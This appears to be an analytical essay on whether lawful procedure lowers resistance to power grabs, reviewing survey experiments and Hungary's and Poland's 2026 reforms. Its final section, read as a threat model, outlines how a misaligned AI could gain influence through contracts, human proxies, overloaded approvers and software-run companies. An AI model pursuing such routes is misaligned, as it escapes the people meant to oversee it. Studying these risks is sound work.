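*The Procedure of Democratic Erosion* (2024) tests whether legal form matters by keeping the goal the same and changing only the method. Cope and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 Americans in late 2020 about two proposals: a third term for Donald Trump, which he had suggested himself, and term limits for Supreme Court judges, an old idea that people had come to associate with Joe Biden. Each respondent read about one of seven methods. The most lawful was a constitutional amendment, and others included a new interpretation by the courts,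 threats against judges and ignoring the law.

Support for both proposals depended mainly on party and policy preferences. The method also mattered in some cases, but only to the leader's own side. Trump's supporters were more willing to accept a third term through an amendment or a court ruling than through less lawful means. His opponents disliked the idea about equally whatever the method. The pattern was similar for Biden's proposal.

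This effect is more limited than the idea of stealth suggests. Legal form seems to have reassured people who already liked the leader and wanted to feel that he was acting properly. It didn't soften his opponents' opposition, as it should have if it worked by confusing them. But he may most need to reassure his supporters. A leader with a majority can stay in office without his opponents' votes, but he is in trouble if a tenth of his own voters, or a few of his own members of parliament, decide that he has gone too far.

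Polls on the same question five years later are harder to interpret. The Hill's *Most Republicans say Trump should not seek third term* reported a spring 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53 per cent of Republicans said he should not run again, so a plain constitutional ban mattered to many of his own voters. By August, a poll reported by Semafor found Republicans leaning the other way, while 91 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of independents opposed a third term. The two polls may not be comparable, and neither included a question about whether a lawful route would change respondents' views.

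### Spotting the early steps

Other experiments test ideas closely related to legal form, such as the idea that the public fails to react to groundwork actions. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, tested this on 2,914 American adults in August 2022. One group read that a party in another state had passed a law letting the legislature review the counting of votes and accept or reject the result. The story was based on a bill that Arizona legislators had introduced earlier that year. A second group read the same story plus an ending in which the party lost the next election, claimed on very little evidence that it had been rigged, and used the law to reject the result. A control group read about an action that did not threaten democracy.

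In a further experiment, 2,694 people read about the law without the ending. Some were also given a sponsor's explanation that the law would strengthen democracy, either by preventing fraud or by protecting the right to vote.

| What people read | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the party's action |
|---|---|---|
| August: harmless action | 44% | 58% |
| August: the law | 65% | 45% |
| August: the law, then the rejected election | 75% | About 33% |
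| October: the law, no reason given | 68% | 34% |
| October: the law, to prevent fraud | 53% | 49% |
| October: the law, to protect voting rights | 55% | 43% |

People were better at spotting the threat in the groundwork law than the theory predicts. The law alone raised the share who saw a threat by 21 points, and adding the rejected election raised it by another ten. Nearly two thirds of respondents were worried before any election had been rejected. But about 45 per cent supported the law, and a sentence or two from a politician cut the share who saw a threat by 13 to 15 points.

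In Clayton's story, the party rejected the election lawfully, following a procedure that its own law had created, and three quarters of readers still called it a threat. That is some evidence that people can recognize a power grab despite its legality once they see the result. But Clayton did not set out to test this. The effect of legal approval was left for a separate study, so no version of the story had the party reject the election illegally.

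The same law, presented without a reason, had 45 per cent support in August and 34 per cent in October. Each experiment assigned people to groups at random, so the groups within it are comparable, but the gap between the two samples is a reason not to treat any single percentage as a measure of what Americans think.

### Whether the order matters

In the formal models of backsliding, a leader gains by starting small. Yeung (2025) tested this in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* with a survey of 4,234 Americans in January 2024. Respondents imagined a state governor from their own party who agreed with them on taxes, school funding, immigration and marijuana. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which some American states allow before a term ends.

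An earlier survey of 1,568 people had ranked the six actions by how much they harmed democracy. The mildest was barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities. The worst was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission to give the governor's party more control over elections. One group read the actions from mildest to worst, another from worst to mildest, and a third in a mixed order. A fourth group read about controversial actions by a governor that broke no democratic principle, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget.

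| Order of actions | Voted to remove after one action | Had done so after two | Had done so after all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 30% | 46% | About 81% |
| Worst first | 52% | 68% | About 81% |

Starting small delayed the backlash against the governor, but by the end both groups had turned against the governor in equal numbers. Yeung kept the recall rules fixed, so respondents never lost their chance to act, but in a real country a leader might use the delay to take over the body that runs the next election. The mixed order protected the governor about as well as the gradual one. A leader who wants to avoid a backlash seems mainly to need to avoid opening with the worst step, and careful planning after that may add little.

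These results probably overstate how vigilant the public is. Even when the governor had done nothing undemocratic, 60 per cent of respondents voted at some point to remove a politician of their own party who shared their views. American voters have only ever removed two governors in a recall vote. Respondents only had to tick a box, no candidate from the other party was waiting to take over, and nobody defended what the governor had done. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than the removal rate in either one. About 19 per cent stayed loyal to the undemocratic governor throughout, compared with 40 per cent for the merely controversial one.

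### Reasons that leaders give

Leaders who weaken checks on their power usually say that they are defending democracy. In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) tested how well this works on 5,008 people. They surveyed 3,008 of them, all Americans, in the last days before the 2024 presidential election. The Americans read a short news article about a state law that let a senior official appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. The article said that either Democrats or Republicans had written the law. In some versions the party said that its majority gave it a mandate, in others it said that the opposing party was planning fraud, and in the rest it declined to comment. Every version also quoted criticism of the law from an opponent and a non-partisan group.

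People's support for the law was 10 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when their own party had passed it. The reasons the party gave changed support by one point or less. Many respondents had hardly taken in the reasons, since only 59 per cent could say afterwards which one the article had given.

In their experiment with 2,000 people in Poland, Bor and Mazepus therefore made sure that respondents paid attention. Anyone who misremembered the article, which was about a party taking control of public television, had to read it again. The talk of a mandate still made no clear difference to support, while the claim that the opposition was dangerous raised it by four points. Among people who liked the governing party, the two arguments raised support by six and eight points respectively, but neither changed the views of people who disliked it. Support was 20 points higher when the respondent's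 favourite party was in charge than when their least favourite was.

Clayton's politicians were much more persuasive, probably because the studies were designed differently. Only the sponsor spoke in Clayton's version, while the article that Bor and Mazepus wrote always included a reply from critics, as is usual in a country with a free press. A weakness in the American experiment may also have hidden an effect. Its question described the law to everyone as one "passed to prevent fraud in elections", so even people who had read no justification from the party got one from the researchers.

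If the contrast between the two studies is real, leaders' reasons are most persuasive when nobody contradicts them. The governments that Scheppele and Corrales describe moved early against the newspapers and broadcasters that would have challenged those reasons.

### Voters who think that winning is enough

Some voters may accept an expansion of a leader's power even without a legal form. Bor and Mazepus cite *The Majoritarian Threat to Liberal Democracy*, by Grossman and colleagues, which found that many voters "view popularly elected leaders' actions as inherently democratic". To these voters, a leader's election justifies what he does next, and a court that stops him looks undemocratic. In experiments in Britain and Spain, people endorsed expanding executive power or limiting judicial independence when researchers gave them a majoritarian reason. But other researchers found that people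 in Germany and Poland objected more to weakening rights and checks than to weakening majority rule.

If Grossman and colleagues are right about a large share of voters, legal procedure matters less than Scheppele supposes. A leader would need to win a real election and could treat the rest as detail. The difference may be small in practice, because a leader who wins by enough can usually change the law too.

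People also excuse rule-breaking as retaliation. In 2023, Lupu and colleagues asked people in fifteen Latin American countries whether politicians they supported could justifiably act "at the margin of the law" if the other side did so. Agreement ranged from 28 per cent in Colombia to 60 per cent in El Salvador and was above half in seven countries. About as many people agreed that politicians may act this way to keep their promises.

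They then ran an experiment in the United States. All participants read about politicians bending the rules, and half also learned that the politicians' opponents had done something similar first. The stories didn't name any parties.

| Action | Called it justified | Called it justified after the other side's offence |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing districts to win seats | 24% | 37% |
| Adding sympathetic judges to the courts | 31% | 38% |
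| A governor ignoring court rulings | 24% | 32% |

Lupu and colleagues were studying something else, but the middle column bears on legal form. The same share of people called redrawing districts and ignoring a court order justified, although the first is generally lawful in the United States and the second is not. The actions differ in too many other ways for this to settle much, but it suggests that people consider whether a move is fair before they consider whether it is legal.

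Retaliation can lower resistance without legal cover, and it can also be a reason to use lawful methods. In the story of the governor who ignored the courts, the other party had recently packed them. Supporters of Chávez gave a similar reason for enlarging Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal. Once enough people believe that officials who are supposed to be neutral are already partisan, appointing new ones looks like a way to fix the problem.

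### Partisanship as the rival explanation

Svolik's rival account is that voters knowingly excuse their own side's offences, which would mean legal form does very little to lower resistance. A comparison of effect sizes favours his account.

| Experiment | Effect of own party acting | Effect of another feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bor and Mazepus, United States | 10 points | Reasons given: 0 to 1 |
| Bor and Mazepus, Poland | 20 points | Reasons given: 2 to 4 |
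| Clayton, August | 25 to 45 points | Early step rather than power grab: roughly 10 |
| Clayton, October | 32 to 42 points | Reasons given: 9 to 15 |

Bor and Mazepus's points are positions on a scale of support, while Clayton's are percentages of people who support the action. In Clayton's August experiment, more than half of Republicans and nearly half of Democrats supported their own party even when it rejected an election it had lost. It can hardly have mattered to these supporters that the plan was hard to see at the start.

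In a Turkish experiment published in 2022, Şaşmaz, Yagci and Ziblatt altered people's expectations about who would win the first presidential election after the referendum on the executive presidency. Both government and opposition voters changed their views of the new powers depending on who seemed likely to hold them. The constitutional text and the procedure were the same in every version, so people were responding to the prospect of their own side or the other side governing.

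Partisanship does not fully explain weak resistance. In Yeung's experiment, most people turned against a governor of their own party, and those with stronger feelings about the two parties were only slightly more loyal. Independents were slower than partisans to remove the governor who began with the worst actions. Lupu and colleagues point out that democracy has declined in Peru, where only 9 per cent of people identify with a party. In their experiments, people without a party were often the most easily persuaded by talk of retaliation.

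The table also includes experiments that don't compare partisanship with legality. Those by Bor and Mazepus and by Clayton show that partisanship matters more than a leader's reasons. But a legislature passed the law in every version, so they can't show that partisanship matters more than legality. Only Cope and Versteeg compare the two directly, and they found that partisanship clearly mattered more.

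The two explanations probably work together. Party loyalty makes people want to excuse a leader, and a lawful procedure gives them a reason they can state publicly. This would explain the finding that legal form helps only with a leader's own supporters, since other people don't want to excuse the leader. If so, legal methods would most help a leader whose supporters care about the constitution and want to stay loyal, and would help very little in a country where one side already expects the worst of the other. One experiment in one country, in the months around a bitter election, is weak evidence for such a general claim.

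### People a survey leaves out

Most resistance to a power grab has to come from a small number of people with jobs to protect. Survey experiments ask ordinary citizens what they think of a hypothetical politician, so they cannot show how a judge, a general or the head of an election office will behave when ordered to help.

Legal form probably matters more to such people than to voters. A civil servant can cite the law when refusing an unlawful order, and may break the law by obeying it, but can be dismissed for refusing a lawful one. Venezuela's attorney general, Luisa Ortega, had served the government for more than nine years when she denounced it in March 2017, two days after the Supreme Tribunal took over parliament's powers. She had stayed through a long series of measures that were easier to defend as legal. Her case fits the theory, but Maduro was also deeply unpopular by then, and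 she may have been thinking of her own future.

Surveys also miss the reactions of foreign governments. Regional bodies with democracy clauses, such as the African Union, have less basis for acting when a leader follows the amendment procedure. The West African bloc ECOWAS suspended Niger in October 2009 after its president dissolved parliament and the court that had ruled against him, then extended his term through a referendum. Rwanda's 2015 amendment drew criticism from the United States and the European Union but no suspension. This contrast is at most weak evidence that legal form lowers resistance, because the countries differ in other ways and donors had been pleased with Rwanda's economic record.

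Protest is the hardest kind of resistance to predict from opinions. About 3,000 protesters in Asunción, backed by the Church, helped to stop an amendment that had majorities in both chambers, though so few people would barely show up in a national poll. Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, faced much larger unrest when he removed his own term limit in 2008. Opposition members walked out of parliament, and riots spread through several cities, partly over food and fuel prices. Biya sent in troops, who killed dozens of people, and the amendment passed. In Burkina Faso six years later, the army did not save Compaoré, and took power itself after he had gone. Both presidents had followed the legal procedure for amendment, but crowds protested anyway, and whether they succeeded depended on the army.

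## Can the same legal steps be told apart when they are used to restore democracy?

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won more than two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2026, so it could rewrite the constitution without any other party's consent, as Viktor Orbán's Fidesz had done after 2010. Tisza amended the constitution in June and again in July, and in December it published a plan for replacing it. Magyar says he is restoring the rule of law, but Orbán also gave respectable reasons in 2011, and many of the legal steps are the same. Hungary is therefore a rare test of whether scholars can use definitions built largely around Orbán to distinguish him from a successor who wants to undo his work.

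### An eight-year limit on prime ministers

On 15 June Hungary's parliament voted 135 to 50, with six abstentions, to limit prime ministers to eight years in total, counting every term since May 1990. According to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026), the limit immediately bars only Orbán, who had served for twenty years. Magyar can stay until 2034 at the latest. The same amendment let parliament abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up in 2023, and dissolve the foundations to which Fidesz had transferred public assets.

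Two Tisza members proposed the amendment in their own names, so no public consultation took place. Fidesz had used the same method for its election law in 2011. Magyar had at least promised the main points during the campaign, and after criticism a committee changed the text so that the state would take back only the assets it had given the foundations.

Fidesz called the amendment a "Lex Orbán" and said it was retroactive. The constitutional lawyer Péter Stánicz told Telex that it was not, because it governs only who may hold the office in future. He is probably right about the law, but Fidesz still has a point that the amendment was tailored to Orbán. If Tisza had counted only service from 2026 onwards, the limit would have applied equally to Magyar, so the only practical effect of counting earlier terms is to exclude Orbán.

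### Ending a president's term by amendment

The next amendment, the seventeenth, went much further. The government published a draft on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*, 2026).

According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the amendment ended the term of the state president, Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. It restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them, including the court's president, Péter Polt. It also barred anyone who has sat in parliament for twelve years from standing again.

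Other provisions undid particular Fidesz devices. The Constitutional Court can again review laws on taxes and the budget, and its judges again elect their own president. Fewer subjects require a cardinal law. The Fiscal Council lost its veto over the budget, which removed the trap that Scheppele had described.

Hungary's president has limited powers but can send a law back to parliament or refer it to the Constitutional Court. The ordinary way to remove a president is impeachment, which requires proof of an intentional breach and a decision by the Constitutional Court. Magyar's government did not trust the court because Fidesz had filled it. The government first called on President Sulyok to resign, and in polls about 70 per cent of people wanted him to leave office.

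Sulyok expected the amendment and asked two bodies for help before anyone had published a draft. He asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term. Seven of its judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda. Sulyok also wrote to the Venice Commission on 29 May. Its president came to Budapest on 2 July, and the talks covered the timing of the amendment, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission President concludes visit to Hungary*. The Commission scheduled its opinion for October, but Parliament voted eleven days after the visit.

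Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his term after the government said it would start proceedings against him if he refused. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reported that he maintained that no democratic mandate entitles a majority to violate fundamental constitutional principles. The Speaker of parliament, Ágnes Forsthoffer, then took over his duties until parliament chose a successor.

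The Venice Commission has not yet given its opinion. *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026) reports that the Commission expects to adopt one on 11 or 12 December, and that the Hungarian government has asked it to cover the making of the new constitution as well.

### Defenders and critics

The constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defended President Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). He had signed the fifteenth amendment without comment in 2025, although it let a minister suspend the citizenship of dual nationals and laid the ground for banning Budapest Pride. He objected only when his own post was at stake. Chronowski also denies that the clause was aimed at a person in the objectionable sense, since parliament could have elected him again and the target of a truly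 tailor-made law is hidden behind general wording.

Her first point is strong, but her second is weak because nobody expected Tisza to re-elect him, and being open about the target does not protect the next official. She mentions two similar earlier clauses in Orbán's constitution, which ended the terms of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, and the data protection commissioner. European courts ruled against Hungary over both removals, so these precedents support her argument only if a good purpose changes the verdict.

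Other defenders make a practical case. The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary's New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?* argues that the transition remains in danger as long as Orbán's constitution and loyalists stay in place. In *Strategic maneuver*, Huq wants Magyar to root out "Fidesz obstructionists" as a lesson to other democracies.

In *Peter Magyar is trying to fire up Hungarian democracy* (2026), published by the Centre for European Reform, a London research institute, the centre's Zselyke Csaky described an amendment designed to force people out as "not great" for the rule of law. Gizińska warns that any later government with a two-thirds majority could use the precedent against a prosecutor general or the head of the State Audit Office.

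In October Sadurski questioned Tisza's mandate because the electoral system had inflated its majority. He described Magyar as fighting Fidesz with its own weapons, and left open whether this would be good for Hungarian democracy. His argument also applies to every majority that Fidesz won from 2010 on.

Some of the steps match closely.

| Legal step | Under Orbán | Under Magyar |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment or new constitution ends a named office-holder's term | President of the Supreme Court, 2012 | State president, 2026 |
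| Age limit applied to sitting judges | Ordinary judges, lowered from 70 to 62 | Constitutional judges, restored at 70 |
| Members propose the text, so no consultation | Election law, 2011 | Limit on prime ministers, 2026 |
| Neutral rule that hurts mainly the other side | Single round of voting, 2011 | Twelve-year limit on members, 2026 |

### Plans for a new constitution

The government calls these changes transitional. On 4 December it opened a bill on drafting a new constitution to public comment until 15 January. *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár, 2026) describes the proposed forty-member advisory body. The governing party would nominate ten members, the parliamentary opposition six and parties outside parliament four. Civic groups would choose seven, law faculties and academic institutes ten, and the bar, the National Judicial Council and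 the prosecutor general one each. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and the result to be confirmed by referendum.

Fidesz wrote its constitution behind closed doors and held no referendum, so the plan is better on paper. But the political scientist Gábor Török, quoted in Gábor's *Így készül az új alkotmány* (2026), points out that the body will decide nothing and the government will write the final text. He still thinks the bill shows self-restraint. The day after the election, Verfassungsblog's *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (2026) warned that a constitutional majority could make law in the same exclusionary way as the old regime.

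The referendum may be the harder part. Magyar Nemzet's *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), from a daily close to Fidesz, argues that the vote could easily be invalid under the present rules. A Hungarian referendum counts only if more than half of all eligible voters cast a valid vote, so opponents can defeat a proposal by staying at home. Fidesz wrote that rule, and its own referendums of 2016 and 2022 failed under it. The government could lower the threshold, and would have a good argument for doing so, but it would be choosing the rules of its own referendum, as Chávez did in 1999.

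### Poland, where the votes were missing

In Poland, the government trying to restore democracy has lacked both a constitutional majority and the votes to override a presidential veto. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm. An override takes three fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone votes, and President Duda came from Law and Justice. In 2024 parliament passed new laws on the National Council of the Judiciary and the Constitutional Tribunal. Duda sent both to the Tribunal instead of signing them, and neither took effect. Law and Justice's majority had elected all of the Tribunal's judges. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda in August 2025 with Law and Justice's support, has kept using the veto.

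So the Polish government used powers it already had. In its first week, the culture minister dismissed the heads of public television and radio by acting as the companies' shareholder, which bypassed a media council that Law and Justice had created. In March 2024 the Sejm passed a resolution declaring that the three disputed judges were not members of the Tribunal. The government then stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments.

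In 2016 Law and Justice's government broke the same article of the constitution in the same way. Tusk's government has a better excuse, because the European Court of Human Rights had held that a panel with a disputed judge was not a lawful tribunal. But that excuse does not cover judgments by panels without such a judge, and the government left those unpublished too. An observer looking only for clear breaches would have to count this as one.

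Law and Justice broke Poland's constitution in places, while Fidesz changed Hungary's, and their successors differ in the same way. Two days after Hungary's election, Verfassungsblog's *The Case for Constitutional Disobedience* (2026) argued that ignoring parts of Fidesz's constitution might be justified because its mechanisms could obstruct reform. Magyar did not need to do this, because his 141 seats were enough to amend the constitution. How closely a government follows legal procedure when restoring democracy is therefore better evidence of how many seats it holds than of what it intends.

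### Does the change make alternation harder?

Varol's test is whether a change makes it harder for power to pass between parties. Orbán's district map and his unequal treatment of voters abroad made it harder. So did the long terms he gave his appointees, though less directly, because another party could still win an election but would then struggle to govern.

Most of the 2026 changes pass this test. With fewer cardinal laws and no Fiscal Council veto, any future government with a simple majority, including a Fidesz one, can carry out its programme. Tisza would also benefit if it won in 2030 with fewer than two thirds of the seats. The limit on prime ministers passes too, at least as Varol frames the question, because Fidesz can put forward somebody else, though that may not satisfy voters who want Orbán back.

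The twelve-year limit on members of parliament does badly. It prevents 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing at the next election. Most of Tisza's members first entered parliament in 2026, so it won't stop them from standing until 2038 if elections are held every four years. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) found that the limit disproportionately affected only the government's opponents, that nobody had announced it before the election, and that it had nothing to do with restoring the rule of law. The Committee is a human rights group that had opposed Orbán for years, so its criticism carries some weight. It urged the government to drop the limit, but the government kept it.

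Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up Hungary*, proposes a stricter rule, that the losers of an election may contest the next one on the same terms unless the opposition agrees to change them. This usefully avoids guessing at motives, but applied literally, it would let Fidesz veto the repair of the district map it drew for itself.

Fidesz and Tisza might agree on electoral reform, because Fidesz would now gain from a fairer system than the disproportional one it built. Magyar says the next election will take place under new rules. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele regards that election, rather than the one Tisza has already won, as the real test of democracy.

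### Less democratic than what?

Landau asks whether a change leaves the state significantly less democratic than before, so the answer depends on the starting point. When Fidesz took power in 2010, Hungary had a Constitutional Court that annulled governments' laws, and Polt was not yet the prosecutor. Tisza began in 2026 with the institutions Fidesz had left. Ending an official's term early can therefore damage democracy in the first situation and repair it in the second.

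On that reasoning, the July amendment as a whole does well on Landau's test. The court regained a field of law that it had lost in 2010, and the budget trap is gone. But this depends on accepting that Hungary was barely democratic under Orbán, which his supporters deny. They would compare July 2026 with June 2026 and see a president removed. The test therefore works best among people who already agree on how democratic the country was before the change.

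Scheppele's warning sign is an elected leader's attack on the bodies that check him. It fits Magyar uncomfortably well if read literally. Within ten weeks of his taking office, his majority had removed the state president and the president of the Constitutional Court and had abolished the Fiscal Council's veto. All three could have obstructed him.

Magyar's defenders answer that these bodies were not really checks, because they never checked Orbán. This is partly right, since an official who obstructs only one party is a bad check. But he still obstructs that party's leader, so Magyar has more freedom once the official is gone. It helps to consider changes to an office's powers separately from changes in who holds it. Fidesz filled the Constitutional Court and took powers away from it, while Tisza removed four judges and gave the court powers back. A leader who planned to escape review would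 be unlikely to restore the court's review of his own budgets, unless he was confident he could choose the judges.

Much therefore depends on who picks the replacements. The draft brought back the old retirement age and the internal election of the court's president, but not the old committee on which each party had one seat. The Helsinki Committee objected to this and proposed ending the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition support, provided that the current opposition got a real say in choosing their successors. That would have been a much bigger purge, but easier to defend, because the same criterion applies to every judge and nobody has to rate their decisions. Under the government's version, eleven judges from Orbán's time remained, so Tisza did not capture the court at once, but it can fill the vacancies alone.

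### Internal and external standards

Francisca Pou Giménez, a scholar of constitutional change, distinguishes internal standards for amendments, which come from a country's own constitutional order, from external ones such as international norms. Both Hungarian governments met the main internal standard, a two-thirds vote, but did poorly on consultation. Fidesz hurried its constitution through parliament, and Tisza passed the July amendment only three weeks after publishing it. The Helsinki Committee reads Hungarian law as requiring at least eight days for public comment on such a draft, so Tisza's five-day deadline for comments may have broken the law.

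The external standards come mainly from the Venice Commission. Its March 2026 opinion on Poland treated security of tenure as a means of protecting the rule of law, one that a state may set aside if the two conflict. The Helsinki Committee draws four conditions from the opinion: the state must give clear, public reasons, consult widely beforehand, avoid disproportionate harm to the people affected, and use an independent procedure to select their successors.

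Sulyok's removal meets few of these criteria. The official explanation in the draft was a "serious loss of public trust", with no account of what he had done wrong. The public had five days to comment. Tisza's own majority could choose the next president. Whether Sulyok suffered disproportionate harm is arguable. Gizińska lists the Helsinki Committee among the critics of ending his term by a one-off amendment, but in its June opinion the Committee considered that method permissible as an exception. It objected to the missing reasons and the haste, which the government could have fixed in a few weeks.

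Orbán's removal of Baka was worse by these standards because it punished Baka for his opinions. Like Baka, Sulyok had no effective way to challenge his removal in court. But a head of state is a political figure, so the protection Baka had as a judge may not extend to Sulyok.

### When an amendment is itself unconstitutional

Some courts go further and annul amendments that parliament passed by the correct procedure. They usually reason that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy it. Germany's 1949 constitution lists principles that no amendment may touch, including human dignity and democracy. India's has no such list, but in 1973 its Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any article as long as it did not damage the constitution's "basic structure". Two years later it used this doctrine to strike down an amendment clause that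 barred courts from reviewing Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's disputed election.

The Czech Constitutional Court decided a case much closer to Sulyok's in 2009. Parliament had passed a constitutional act that shortened its own current term to allow an early election. The court annulled the act because it was a one-off decision about a particular parliament, while the power to amend the constitution covers general rules. The main parties had supported the act, and there was no sinister plan behind it.

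Under the Czech reasoning, courts would probably strike down both the clause that ended Baka's term and the one that ended Sulyok's. Judges would not have to assess anyone's motives, but for the same reason they could not use the test to distinguish a government that dismantles democracy from one that restores it. The Indian test could allow that distinction, because the 2013 amendment that barred Hungary's Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of amendments would clearly be open to challenge, while ending one president's term leaves the office and the method of electing him intact. But judges would then have to decide what the basic structure is and whether the existing arrangements still embody it.

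None of this was available in Hungary, because Fidesz's 2013 amendment allowed Sulyok to refer Tisza's amendments to the Constitutional Court only on procedural grounds. A stronger doctrine would also have left the decision to the judges whose seats were at stake.

### Motives, and Tushnet's objection

The tests mostly agree about the extremes. Orbán's district map fails nearly all of them, and restoring review of the budget passes them all. The twelve-year limit does badly on alternation and on the external standards, and it looks wrong whatever one thinks of Magyar's character. But whether the removals look like a repair or a capture depends on whether one thinks he wants an independent presidency or a loyal one.

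The Helsinki Committee's remedy is for the government to explain its reasons in detail in writing. Critics can check a specific charge, such as a named law that Sulyok should have sent back, against the record, and a later majority without such a charge would find it harder to cite the precedent. Reasons alone prove little, since Fidesz also gave plausible ones for most of what it did, but detailed reasons would give critics much more to test than the one-line explanation did.

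The legal scholar Mark Tushnet has a more basic objection to this literature. In *Power to the People* (2021), he and Bojan Bugarič argue that populist government is not inherently at odds with constitutionalism, and that scholars should examine each change in its political context. A new majority often finds its predecessors' appointees in the courts and agencies, and using lawful means to get past them can be a legitimate way to carry out what voters chose. On this view, writers who condemn such moves in general treat liberal institutions as neutral, although earlier election winners partly shaped them. Many people who dislike this argument when populists make it have used it to defend Magyar.

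The objection is fair, and it weakens Scheppele's warning sign more than Varol's test, because an attack on existing checks looks the same whoever created them. But it doesn't excuse everything. Tushnet and Bugarič do not defend Orbán's record, and by 2014 his new election rules had clearly helped Fidesz. Tisza has not yet written the election law under which it will have to defend its own majority.

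## Through what legal forms could an AI system hold influence?

Every leader described so far held office before changing any law, but an AI system has no office or voters. To gain influence lawfully, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) would have to work through people and organisations that the law recognises. Legal scholars have written about several such routes, mostly while working on other problems, such as who pays when software causes harm.

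### Contracts without a person

Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue in one's own name. Human beings have it, and statutes grant it to companies, but AI systems don't have it. The law treats an AI system as a tool, so its actions count as those of the person or firm that deployed it.

In a small Canadian case in 2024, Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that bereaved travellers could claim a discount after their flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

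Software can make agreements that bind its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed its terms. A federal statute of 2000 requires the software's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. An AI purchasing system can therefore commit a firm to a deal that nobody there has read, but the firm owns the goods and owes the money.

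The word "agent" is misleading because, in the law of agency, an agent is someone who can bind another person, the principal, by acting for them. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that both must be persons. So an AI cannot legally employ anyone. People who did what it asked would be acting in their own names, would own whatever they bought, and could keep it without breaching any duty to the AI.

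### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), Tennessee's governor signed a law that excludes AI from the definition of a person. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, and legislators in Ohio, Missouri and elsewhere have introduced others.

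Sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood are often less worried about powerful AI than about companies that would blame it. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that lawmakers and lawyers fear personhood would let companies evade responsibility, as Air Canada tried to do. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law that would deny AI personhood and prevent its use to avoid criminal liability.

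The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature, because some also declare that AI cannot be conscious and none includes a way to reopen the question. That overstates how final they are, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein raise a different objection in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) instead think, in *The Rights Monster*, that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and they recommend that human beings keep control.

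Without legal personhood, an AI cannot own a factory or sue a government, but a factory owner can still do whatever the AI recommends. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* addresses influence more directly, because it would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

### People who sign

The simplest route is a proxy, a person or organisation that serves another's ends, knowingly or not. Adults may take advice from almost anyone, and the law mainly concerns who made the decision. If a manager approves a purchase because an AI recommended it, the decision is legally the manager's.

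Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be a natural person. Its corporate statute protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advice, but it refers to advice from a "person", so it is unclear whether a director who relied on software alone would have the same protection.

Human approval works as a check only if the person approving has the time, knowledge and freedom to refuse. Suppose an official receives 200 recommendations a day from an AI system. Reviewing each for two minutes would take six hours and forty minutes, so the official will probably approve most of them at a glance. The records would show that a human made all 200 decisions, even though whoever controlled the system had settled nearly all of them.

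Courts can sometimes look beyond who formally makes a decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a German credit-scoring agency, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the bank drew strongly on it. This ruling helps someone who has been refused a loan and knows why, but it would help much less if no particular person had a reason to complain.

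### A company run by software

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that software could run a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business, with no human in charge. An LLC's owners, called members, write an operating agreement that sets most of the company's internal rules. American law gives them great freedom over what to put in it.

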